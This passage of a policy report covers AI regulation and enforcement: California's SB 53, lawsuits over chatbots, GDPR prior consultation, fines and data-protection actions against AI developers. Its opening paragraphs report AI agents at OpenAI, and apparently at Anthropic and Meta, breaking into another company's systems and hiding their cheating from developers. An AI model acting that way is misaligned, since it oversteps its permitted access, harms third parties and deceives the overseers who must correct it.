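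SB 53 did not apply, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1bn in property damage. A break-in that exposes another company's systems will usually fall far short of that.

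One part of the definition comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone could argue that OpenAI's agents met it when they hid their cheating. The law does not specify how large an increase is material, so a developer has a lot of room to decide that it need not report.

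A company that investigates slowly also gets longer to report, because California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. New York's reporting period may start sooner, but its law and Illinois's both take their definition of an incident from California's, so a similar break-in would probably fall outside all three laws.

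European rules may reach further. The code of practice asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. The AI Office does not publish these reports, so it is not known whether OpenAI filed one.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks leaving out such hacks was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by making things harder for competitors.

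State officials used other powers instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

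In November, Bonta sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accused the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. Public nuisance is a legal doctrine against conduct that endangers or interferes with a whole community. A court can order the defendant to stop or to pay for removing the danger, and that payment could far exceed $1m. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI, under the state's consumer-protection law and common law.

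These cases could take years. By early December, there were no publicly known fines or damages awards over the agent incidents, and no state had announced a suit against Anthropic or Meta, which had disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did.

The companies had started to change their practices before Bonta's subpoena or lawsuit. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety rules because of the incident. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, in which it found the three incidents it reported in July and later a fourth. Fear of enforcement may have contributed to these changes, but no one had yet been penalised under any law.

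### Lawsuits over chatbots

Private lawsuits over chatbots began earlier and rely on ordinary liability law. The first major case was against Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters and is not a leading frontier developer. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in Florida on 22 October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She claimed that the product was defectively designed, and that the company had failed to warn users and acted negligently.

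On the same day, Character.AI announced stronger protections for users under 18 and a pop-up directing people to a suicide helpline. The company had probably started work on these before the suit was filed, since they would be hard to build in a day, but it might have known that a suit or press coverage was coming. Two Texas families sued on 9 December. Three days later, the company announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers and promised parental controls, just as the Texas attorney general was opening an investigation.

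In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. This made it more likely that Character.AI would have to pay.

On 29 October 2025, the company announced its largest change, saying it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. By then, it had been facing Garcia's lawsuit for a year. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it in September, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. The lawsuits were probably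 not the only cause, although they had supplied much of the material for the news reports and the hearings.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. A settlement can compensate a family, but other developers learn little from it about what the law requires of them.

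The timing is clearer at OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April. They claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking, that its design was defective and that the company had released GPT-4o, the model he used, without adequate testing. OpenAI acknowledged in a post that day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced on 2 September that parental controls would arrive within a month, and launched them on 29 September.

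The lawsuit came before the controls, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the signing of California's chatbot law. But on 18 August the New York Times had already published a mother's account of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT before the daughter's suicide. California's legislature was already considering its bill, and OpenAI had been working on how its models respond to distress. The suit probably accelerated the controls, but they might have appeared later without it.

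In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs had filed seven more suits over suicides and delusions that month. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had fed his paranoia.

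Many of the complaints blamed GPT-4o for flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had tried to remove it the previous August, before the Raines sued, but brought it back after users objected. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep the model, but commercial reasons could also explain the removal.

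These changes may not have protected people. Parental controls work only if parents use them and a teenager does not open another account. Character.AI's age limit depends on identifying children correctly, and those it excludes can go to other chatbots. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations, including those about suicide and psychosis. This is better evidence than the existence of a new setting, but OpenAI did the measuring itself and assessed the model's replies, not their effects on users.

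## How does prior consultation under the GDPR work, and who uses it?

The GDPR has a longer record than any law on frontier models. Under its prior consultation procedure, an organisation must ask its data-protection authority for advice before using personal data in a way that it believes would remain highly risky despite its precautions. In most countries with published figures, very few organisations have done so, while informal advice appears to be much more common.

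### From risk assessment to advice

Under Article 35, an organisation first decides whether its plan is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives three examples: using sensitive data such as health records on a large scale, systematically monitoring public places on a large scale, and profiling people automatically to make decisions with serious effects on them. If a high risk is likely, the organisation must carry out an impact assessment that describes the plan and its purpose, considers whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to reduce them.

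Article 36 of the GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) then requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to consult the authority if the assessment shows a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, the duty would cover almost every impact assessment, because most risky projects would be dangerous without precautions.

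Regulators read it more narrowly. *Prior Consultation*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, requires a request only if high risks remain after the organisation has applied its safeguards. Poland's authority also considers cost, and expects a request when an organisation cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means.

Suppose a hospital wants to install cameras that recognise patients with dementia who wander off. Its assessment finds a high risk that staff could also use the cameras to follow visitors. If the hospital decides that immediately deleting images of visitors' faces would solve the problem, it can switch on the cameras without consulting the data protection authority. If it finds no workable solution, it must consult the authority first.

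The hospital would send the authority its assessment, along with details of the purpose, the safeguards and who is responsible for the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, plus another six if the plan is complex, and can pause this period while it waits for information. Even without a pause, the 14-week maximum is more than three times the 30 days that American officials get with a frontier model under the June 2026 executive order.

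The authority has to give written advice only if it thinks the plan would break the GDPR. An organisation with a lawful plan may therefore hear nothing, but according to the GDPR's preamble, the authority can still act later. An organisation that receives advice can change its plan, drop it or go ahead anyway, unless the authority has ordered it not to.

### Why the procedure is only partly advisory

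The authority can use any of its Article 58 powers in response to a request. It can demand documents, inspect premises, warn that a plan is likely to break the law, order changes, or ban the use of the data. CAISI can do none of this to a developer that volunteers a model for testing. An organisation that ignores the authority's advice leaves a written record that it knew about the problem, which could count against it if the authority later considers a fine.

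Organisations that meet the test must consult the regulator. Under Article 83(4), failing to consult, or skipping the impact assessment, can bring a fine of up to €10m or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 36 also allows countries to require prior authorisation for some public-interest uses of data, such as in public health. Where they do, the organisation cannot start without the regulator's approval.

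Authorities do use their powers to intervene early. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, surveyed them for the first official evaluation of the GDPR. It reported that by the end of November 2019, authorities in 14 countries had issued warnings about planned uses of data and authorities in 13 had restricted or banned a use. The answers don't show whether any of these cases began with a request for consultation.

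### How many organisations ask

Few figures on formal requests are public. The best comparison comes from *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, October 2020), which reports a survey of authorities by the Polish website GDPR.pl. The table shows the survey's figures beside the EDPB's counts of breach notifications. An organisation must notify its authority when it loses or leaks personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

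| Country | Requests for prior consultation, to October 2020 | Breach notifications, May 2018 to November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5,762 |
| Croatia | 35 | 115 |
| Sweden | 30 | 6,794 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 21,000 |
| Latvia | 5 | 153 |
| Iceland | 5 | 340 |
| Germany | 1 | 45,561 |

The seven countries received 176 requests in more than two years. Over the first 18 months of the GDPR, authorities across Europe received about 275,000 complaints and issued about 785 fines. Poland's authority had given no advice under the procedure and had rejected its first request, from October 2018, for formal defects such as missing information.

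The gaps between countries are too large for differences in risk to explain. Finland, with about 5.5 million people, received 90 requests, while Germany, with more than 80 million, received one. Authorities may have counted different things. The Polish authority said some letters headed "request for prior consultation" turned out to be ordinary questions about the law, and a less strict authority might have counted them. The survey has no figures for Ireland, France, Spain or Denmark.

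Ireland matters most for technology companies, because many of them have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) records 724 consultation requests that year, 413 of them from the private sector. The total covers consultation of every kind, so it cannot be compared directly with the formal requests in the table. In the same year, the authority received 4,660 complaints under the GDPR, about six for every consultation request, and had 83 inquiries open at the end of December (Data Protection Commission, 2021).

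The Irish authority now reports "supervision engagements", which include contacts that it starts itself. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,222 of these, including 352 with technology companies. The companies started 152 of those 352. By comparison, the authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, a category that includes complaints and general requests for guidance. Technology companies are willing to talk to their regulator before or during a project, even though formal consultation is rare elsewhere.

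EU evaluations of the GDPR have paid little attention to prior consultation. For its 2024 evaluation, the European Commission sent authorities a questionnaire, *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023). It asked for yearly numbers of complaints, investigations, corrective measures and fines, but had no question about Article 36. It also asked how often authorities had warned organisations about planned uses of data, but Slovakia's authority replied that it kept no such statistics. An evaluation based on these answers could show how often authorities punished organisations, but very little about what their advice achieved.

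### Why so few ask

The organisation itself decides whether a high risk remains, so it can avoid the procedure by concluding that its safeguards are good enough. It has a reason to conclude this, because if it writes that the risk is still high and then launches without consulting, it has documented its own breach.

Asking can also be expensive. If a company expects to earn €200,000 a week from a new service, a request that delays the launch by the full 14 weeks would cost it €2.8m. If the largest fine it could face for not asking is €10m, a company that cared only about money would ask only if it thought it had more than a 28% chance of having to pay that maximum. To impose the fine, the authority would have to discover the project and show that the company had misjudged the risk. The company could reduce the cost by sending its request while engineers were still building the service.

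Osiej and Czarnecki write that Polish managers are reluctant to contact an authority that seems increasingly willing to issue fines. To test this, they compared fines with consultation requests by country. Finland had issued five fines and received 90 requests, while Germany had issued 26 fines and received one request. But Britain had received only ten requests despite issuing just three fines, and the two writers acknowledge that they have too little data to establish a cause. Organisations also report thousands of breaches, even though a breach report can lead to an investigation too, which suggests that fear of scrutiny is only part of the explanation. Breaches are more common than projects with a high remaining risk, and an organisation that hides one may be exposed by the people whose data it lost.

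Some organisations never consider consulting because they haven't done the impact assessment that comes first. In a 2020 survey of financial technology companies by the Irish authority, only a third of those that replied had carried out an assessment, though some may not have needed one. The authority also found missing assessments when it investigated how Irish local councils used surveillance cameras.

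Low use could also be a sign of success, since the duty improves companies' plans if they reduce risks to avoid consulting. But the figures don't show whether a company fixed a problem or only declared it fixed. To find out, authorities would have to examine a sample of the assessments that didn't lead to a consultation request.

### Prior checking in the EU's own institutions

Until 2018, the EU's institutions had less discretion over when to consult their data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Regulation 45/2001 required them to notify it before starting certain kinds of data use, including handling health data, evaluating staff, and excluding people from a benefit or contract. The EDPS then had two months, which it could extend, to give an opinion. If it gave none in time, the law treated the opinion as favourable. If it foresaw a breach, it proposed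 changes, and it could use binding powers if the institution did not make them.

This procedure, called prior checking, produced hundreds of published opinions. Many early ones concerned systems already running when the EDPS began work in 2004, so they were not advice before launch. The number of opinions also measures only participation, not whether the institutions followed the recommendations.

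The EU institutions have followed rules much like the GDPR's since December 2018, and they now consult the EDPS only if their own assessment leaves a high risk. In November 2024 the EDPS presented a survey of how they were carrying out impact assessments, which it had conducted partly because of a shortage of prior consultations (García Sánchez, 2024, *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*). The supervisor and the institutions were the same as before, so the change in the rules probably explains most of the decline. This is the clearest evidence that the use of prior consultation depends heavily on who decides whether a review is needed.

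However, bringing back prior checking for every company would strain data protection authorities. In the EDPB's 2020 exercise, authorities in 21 of 30 countries said they lacked resources. They might spend much of their time on routine systems, as the EDPS did with staff appraisals, and have less left for the most dangerous projects.

### Facebook Dating

The best-documented case of advice before launch in Ireland took place outside Article 36. On 3 February 2020, Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it would launch a dating service in the EU ten days later. According to the *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020), this was the first the authority had heard of it, and Facebook supplied no information about its impact assessment. On 10 February, officials inspected the company's Dublin offices and collected documents. The following night, Facebook told the authority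 it had postponed the launch.

A Facebook spokesperson told TheJournal.ie that the company had completed the assessment before the planned launch and shared it when the authority asked. This and the authority's account could both be true. If Facebook believed that its safeguards had dealt with the high risks, it had no duty to consult, and the GDPR does not set a notice period for new products.

The authority questioned Facebook over the following months, and Facebook made several changes before launching the service in October. It agreed not to use sensitive data, such as users' sexual preferences and religious beliefs, for advertising, and to keep sensitive data from the dating service out of the main Facebook service. It moved "prefer not to say" to the top of the list of religions. It also made it clearer during sign-up that Dating was a Facebook product, and revised the consent notice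 to explain the advertising rule. The service opened in 32 European countries, NDTV reported.

The authority almost certainly caused the delay. Facebook abandoned its launch date one day after the inspection. Its spokesperson said the company wanted more time to get the product ready, but that explanation is hard to separate from the authority's intervention. The delay lasted about eight months, much longer than the 14 weeks a formal consultation normally allows.

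The effect on privacy is less certain. The authority had found Facebook's original plans for sensitive data "very unclear", so the company may have given up a planned use or only clarified that it had none. Users cannot easily check whether a company keeps sensitive data out of its advertising systems. The authority published its account in its annual report four months after the launch, too soon to show whether Facebook kept its promises.

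The authority announced no order against the service, but Facebook knew it could face one. Officials had just used a binding power to enter the company's offices. The case therefore fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, though it cannot show what advice alone would have achieved.

Two other Facebook cases in the same annual report had different results. Before Ireland's general election in February 2020, the authority warned that a feature reminding people to vote did not explain how Facebook would use the data it collected. Facebook could not make changes in time, so it withdrew the feature for the election and promised not to use it in other EU elections until it had answered the concerns.

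In early 2019 Facebook itself approached the authority about a tool that would scan posts for signs of suicide risk and alert police or charities. The authority questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health bodies. By late 2020 Facebook was proposing to use the tool only to remove content that broke its rules, and the authority had no significant objection. Review had changed the company's plans again, but people at risk may have lost a chance of help. Nobody tested how accurate the alerts would have been or how police would have responded, so it is unclear whether the change made those people safer overall.

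### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which is separate from the package that amended the AI Act, would replace national lists of when an impact assessment is and is not required with EU-wide ones. It would also introduce a common template and method, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed a common approach but wanted the EDPB to control it, the legal news site Lexgo reports.

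The EDPB has already started on the template for impact assessments. It promised simpler guidance and standard forms in July 2025 (Hayes Solicitors, *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*). Its public consultation on the template closed on 9 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). Member states agreed their position on the wider proposal on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, dated the same day). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the amendments were not yet law (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

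A common template could make it harder for a company to skip awkward questions and easier for authorities to compare assessments. But these changes concern when and how an organisation assesses risk, and it would still decide for itself whether the remaining risk was high enough to require asking for advice.

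## Have GDPR fines and orders changed how companies handle data?

Data-protection authorities can also issue fines, orders and formal warnings after a company has started using personal data. Websites have visibly changed after some of these actions. But authorities take years to decide the largest cases, which are against technology companies, and have collected almost none of the fines.

### How large the fines are, and who has paid

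*GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, counts €7.1bn in fines between May 2018 and January 2026, including about €1.2bn in the latest year. The true total could be higher, because some authorities keep fines confidential. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €4.04bn of the counted fines, and nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies.

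A few cases account for most of the money fined. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists penalties totalling €2.85bn for Meta's companies and €875m for TikTok, which together make up 92% of the Irish total and more than half of the European one. Most fines are far smaller. The law firm CMS counts 588 fines in industry and commerce totalling €395m, and one French fine makes up €150m of that.

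The Irish authority has collected about €20m, or 0.5% of the fines it has imposed, and €17m of that came from one Meta fine. Under Irish law, nobody has to pay until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal postpones collection. Appeals are pending against fines worth about €4bn. Organisations that have paid include a credit union (€5,000), University College Dublin (€70,000) and Bank of Ireland (two fines totalling €1.2m).

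Some appeals against fines succeed. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746m in 2021, and a court upheld the fine in March 2025. A higher court annulled it a year later because the authority had not assessed whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, and had not considered the full range of other measures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The judges agreed that Amazon had broken the law and sent the case back, so Amazon will pay only if the authority imposes a new fine.

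The investigations are slow too. Inquiry numbers appear to show when each case began. If so, the Irish authority took more than six years to fine Meta €251m in December 2024, and about three and a half years to fine TikTok €530m in April 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) describes a 2018 complaint by a man who could not get access to his Facebook data. The case had only reached a draft decision by May 2026.

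A fine deters less when payment is delayed. A company that earns 10% a year on its money can cover a €100m fine due in eight years by setting aside €47m today. If it also thinks it has a one-in-three chance of winning its appeal, the expected penalty falls to about €31m, and it keeps whatever it earns from the fined practice in the meantime.

### What websites did when the GDPR arrived

Outsiders can't see what a company does with data inside its own systems, so most studies of behaviour look at websites. Many web pages load code from other companies that measure visitors or sell advertising, and some of these companies track people from site to site. Researchers can record which companies a page connects to, but their findings may not apply to a bank or a hospital.

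Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, connecting as if from France. One week after the GDPR took effect on 25 May, the sites were using 15% fewer outside vendors. By the end of the year, vendor use had returned to its earlier level overall, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, also found a fall in vendor use across more than 110,000 websites, including some that served audiences outside the EU.

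No authority had fined this industry by the end of 2018, and the first fines came two years later. Johnson and colleagues suspect that websites brought vendors back partly because they no longer expected to be punished, but could not measure those expectations directly. The researchers also had no clean comparison group. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and the researchers estimate that this trend could explain about a fifth of the recovery.

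Sites with a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because the maximum fine is a share of worldwide revenue. A site that earns little from Europeans gains little by tracking them, but risks as large a fine as a site with the same revenue that depends on them. If this explanation is right, the size of the possible fine influenced websites before anyone had paid one.

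*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compares EU publishers with others in a sample of 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 at EU publishers and from 9.3 to 19.4 at the others. If the EU publishers had added as many as the others, they would have had about 27, so the GDPR seems to have prevented about four trackers per publisher, or 15%. More than half of the prevented trackers collect and share personal data.

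That estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have added the same number of trackers, although they started with very different numbers. A larger sample of 29,735 publishers gave a smaller effect, about one tracker per publisher. Even if the larger estimate is right, European publishers tracked visitors more heavily at the end of 2019 than before the GDPR.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compares how 525 popular websites behave when visited from ten countries. Visitors from Germany and Spain, the EU countries in the study, triggered about half as many tracker connections as visitors from outside the EU. Companies that treat visitors differently by location are probably responding to local law, but a study of one point in time cannot show how much of that response is due to fines.

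Reviews of the wider evidence are less encouraging. Lancieri (2022), in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap*, examined 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law and concluded that none had found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, covered 31 studies and found modest gains, along with fewer start-ups, less innovation and more concentrated markets. The reviews differ partly over what counts as meaningful, since readers could disagree about whether four fewer trackers out of 27 is a significant gain. Lancieri's review was also published in January 2022, too early to include the effects of the French fines made public that month.

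### The French cookie fines

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to recognise people. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't need to work, and authorities such as France's insist that refusing must be as easy as accepting. But many sites showed a banner with an "accept" button and either hid the option to refuse in a menu or didn't offer one.

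France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, published new guidance on cookies in October 2020 and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to follow it. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150m and Facebook €60m for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and ordered both to comply within three months. Google announced a new cookie banner on 21 April 2022 and introduced it across the EU.

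Other companies also reacted. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a reject option rose from 3% in September 2018 to 31% in September 2024. In France, the researchers measured an increase of 16% by March 2022 and a further 22% by September 2022. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation or when the grace period ended.

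This is good evidence that a penalty on two famous companies can change what others do, but the sample is small. 81 of the French sites had a banner throughout, and the software detected just over half of the banners that people found in a manual check. Sites elsewhere in Europe also added reject buttons in 2022, so part of the French increase may reflect a wider trend. One of the researchers works at the CNIL.

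The earlier deadline may have had an effect that a count of buttons would not show. Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer vendors around the spring 2021 deadline. The CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) tracked the 1,000 most popular sites in France and found that the share with more than six cookies placed by outside companies before a visitor had made any choice fell from 24% to 12% between January 2021 and August 2022. Websites may have dropped vendors because of the deadline and changed their banners because of the fines. The CNIL was evaluating its own work, however, and had no comparison group.

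According to Dimova and colleagues, the companies that supply ready-made consent banners mostly didn't respond, and most of the improvement came from website owners. But *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes a supplier that added a "Reject All" button in August 2022 because of the French fines, though only for users whom the GDPR protects.

Banners have changed more than privacy has improved. Visitors to sites using that supplier chose "Reject All" about 20% of the time. In a CNIL survey in June 2022, the refusal rate was 39%. The button doesn't protect people who click "accept", and some sites ignore refusals.

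The CNIL also avoided the main cause of delay in Ireland by basing these fines on cookie rules from a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive. That law lets it act against any website with visitors in France. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads a cross-border case, and for Meta that is Ireland. So the best evidence that big fines change behaviour comes from the ePrivacy Directive, which has a shorter decision process than the GDPR.

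### Do stricter authorities get better compliance?

Dimova and colleagues also compared 23 countries and found that reject buttons were more common where authorities had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42). The link with published guidance was stronger (0.62).

Individual countries don't fit either pattern well. Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option in 2024, at 61%, with 15 recorded cases but no fines. Spain had by far the most cases, 74, and reached 43%. Slovakia did as well as Spain with no recorded cases or guidance, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere. Public concern about privacy may make both authorities more active and websites more careful, so the correlations can't show that guidance or enforcement caused the difference.

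Germany offers a better test because its state authorities enforce the same rules with different budgets. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, studied the privacy policies of German firms, which the GDPR requires to be both informative and easy to read. After the law took effect, the policies disclosed more but did not become more readable. An authority can easily check whether a policy names the companies that receive the data, but whether it is clear enough is a matter of opinion.

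*Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, a companion study by Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, found that firms complied better with the readability rule if their state's authority had more money or if their industry was used to scrutiny. States with better-funded authorities may differ in other ways, and a readable policy doesn't prove that a firm handles data well. Still, the result suggests that an authority's capacity to check compliance matters most where a rule is vague.

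### Fines, orders and warnings

A fine punishes a past breach, while an order requires the company to stop or change what it is doing. A formal warning with a deadline gives the company time to fix the problem before the authority decides on a penalty. Large GDPR decisions usually combine a fine with an order, so it is hard to know which one the company responded to.

| Tool | Example | What followed |
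|---|---|---|
| **Warning with a deadline** | 94 French notices to websites, 2021 | CNIL closed the cases after the sites complied |
| **Threat of a complaint** | 500 websites contacted by the privacy group noyb, 2021 | 42% had fixed the problems by August, about three months later |
| **Fine** | Google, €50m, 2019 | Websites used fewer trackers, then more again |
| **Fine and order** | Google, €150m, December 2021 | New banner announced in under four months |
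| **Fine and order to stop** | TikTok, €530m, April 2025 | Appeal pending |

Warnings have the best record of getting recipients to act. After checking 125 websites in 2021, the CNIL sent 94 notices, which it calls orders to comply. It reports that it closed them once the sites had fixed the problems, but it gives no dates. The noyb campaign described by Dimova and colleagues shows how quickly websites can make such changes. Noyb has no legal powers, but it contacted website owners and filed formal complaints with the authorities. Lancieri wants more monitoring by groups like this, funded by successful lawsuits.

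These warnings worked partly because a fine could follow. By the time the CNIL sent its first notices in May 2021, it had already fined Google €100m and Amazon €35m over cookies. Complying was also easy because adding a button to a banner takes little work, although a site may lose advertising income when visitors use the button.

Fines are better than orders at influencing companies that the authority never contacts, because an order binds only the company that receives it, while news of a €150m fine can reach other website owners with similar banners. The effect may fade without further enforcement. Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, reports that the number of trackers fell after Google's €50m fine in 2019 but then rebounded. Reject buttons have continued to spread since 2022, perhaps because visitors, campaigners and authorities can all see whether a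 site has one.

Orders to stop a practice could force the largest changes, but there is less evidence that they have. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2bn and gave it five months to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. That July the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers, so Meta could continue. The Irish decision against TikTok concerned remote access to European users' data by staff of its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. TikTok had six months to comply or suspend transfers to China, and it appealed (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Stopping a transfer could mean rebuilding a company's systems, so companies have much more reason to fight such an order than an order to change a button.

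### Can large companies simply pay?

Defenders of fines argue that the threat persuades executives to pay for compliance staff, and that one decision sets a precedent for a whole industry. There is evidence of extra spending. Dimova and colleagues report that the share of websites using a specialist consent service rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024, and that owners moved towards more elaborate and often more expensive services. But this spending did not guarantee compliance, since only 55% of banners on sites using Cookiebot, the most popular of these services, offered a way to refuse.

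The argument from precedent has more support. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that most websites comply quickly once a ruling condemns a design, while dubious designs spread if no ruling covers them. The finding rests partly on comparisons with older studies that used different samples, but it fits what happened in France. However, a precedent has to be settled to have this effect, and while Meta and TikTok appeal, their competitors can reasonably wait to see whether the Irish authority's reading of the law survives.

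Critics reply that large companies can absorb the fines. The record €1.2bn penalty against Meta was little more than 1% of its 2022 revenue of about $117bn. The law may even have helped the biggest firms against smaller rivals. Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Google's share of all website-vendor links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%.

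Yet Google changed its banner across the EU after a fine it could easily afford. The order set a deadline, and anyone could check whether Google had complied. For a large company, the size of the fine may therefore matter less than whether the authority also demands a specific change and is prepared to act again if the company doesn't make it.

According to CMS, authorities are now moving from landmark cases against technology companies towards routine problems such as online tracking, cybersecurity and supplier supervision. That may improve more companies' behaviour than another billion-euro decision would, because authorities can check compliance in many of these areas and check again later. It would do less to change practices that a company's business depends on, where the company can afford years of appeals.

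## What have data-protection authorities got AI developers to change?

Data-protection authorities have got AI developers to postpone launches, write clearer notices, let people opt out of training and ask users their age. Most of these changes came within weeks of an authority's questions or an urgent order. No documented change followed a fine, and there is evidence in only one case that a developer changed its models.

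| Case | What the authority did | How the developer responded | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard** | Irish questions, May–June 2023 | Launched in the EU about a month late, with more user controls | Inquiry into the underlying model, September 2024 |
| **Meta's AI training** | Irish objections, spring 2024 | Paused in June 2024 | Resumed in May 2025 with wider opt-outs |
| **ChatGPT** | Italian emergency ban, 30 March 2023 | Blocked Italian users, then returned on 28 April with changes | €15m fine in 2024, annulled in 2026 |
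| **Grok's training** | Irish court application, August 2024 | Stopped using the disputed posts within days | Permanent promise in September 2024, new inquiry in April 2025 |
| **DeepSeek** | Italian ban, 30 January 2025 | Said European law did not apply to it | No announced settlement with the authority |
| **Replika** | Italian ban, February 2023; €5m fine, 2025 | Added age checks | Authority still found the checks inadequate |
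| **Clearview AI** | Fines in four EU countries, 2022–2024 | Disputed the authorities' jurisdiction | Not known to have paid |
| **Grok's images** | Canadian, British and Irish investigations, 2026 | Added filters, but refused to suspend the tool | British and Irish cases still open |

### Questions before launch

In May 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, told reporters that by the week of the planned launch the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment (Silicon Republic). Google delayed the launch while it dealt with a detailed set of questions, and released Bard in the EU on 13 July.

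Doyle said the authority's questions led to clearer information for users and changes to their controls, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023). Google also agreed to report back after three months. One of the new controls let people opt out of having their data collected, though Google might have added it anyway, because OpenAI already gave Europeans a similar choice (Fortune, 2023). The delay to Bard's European launch is easier to attribute to the DPC, because Google had named a launch date and then missed it.

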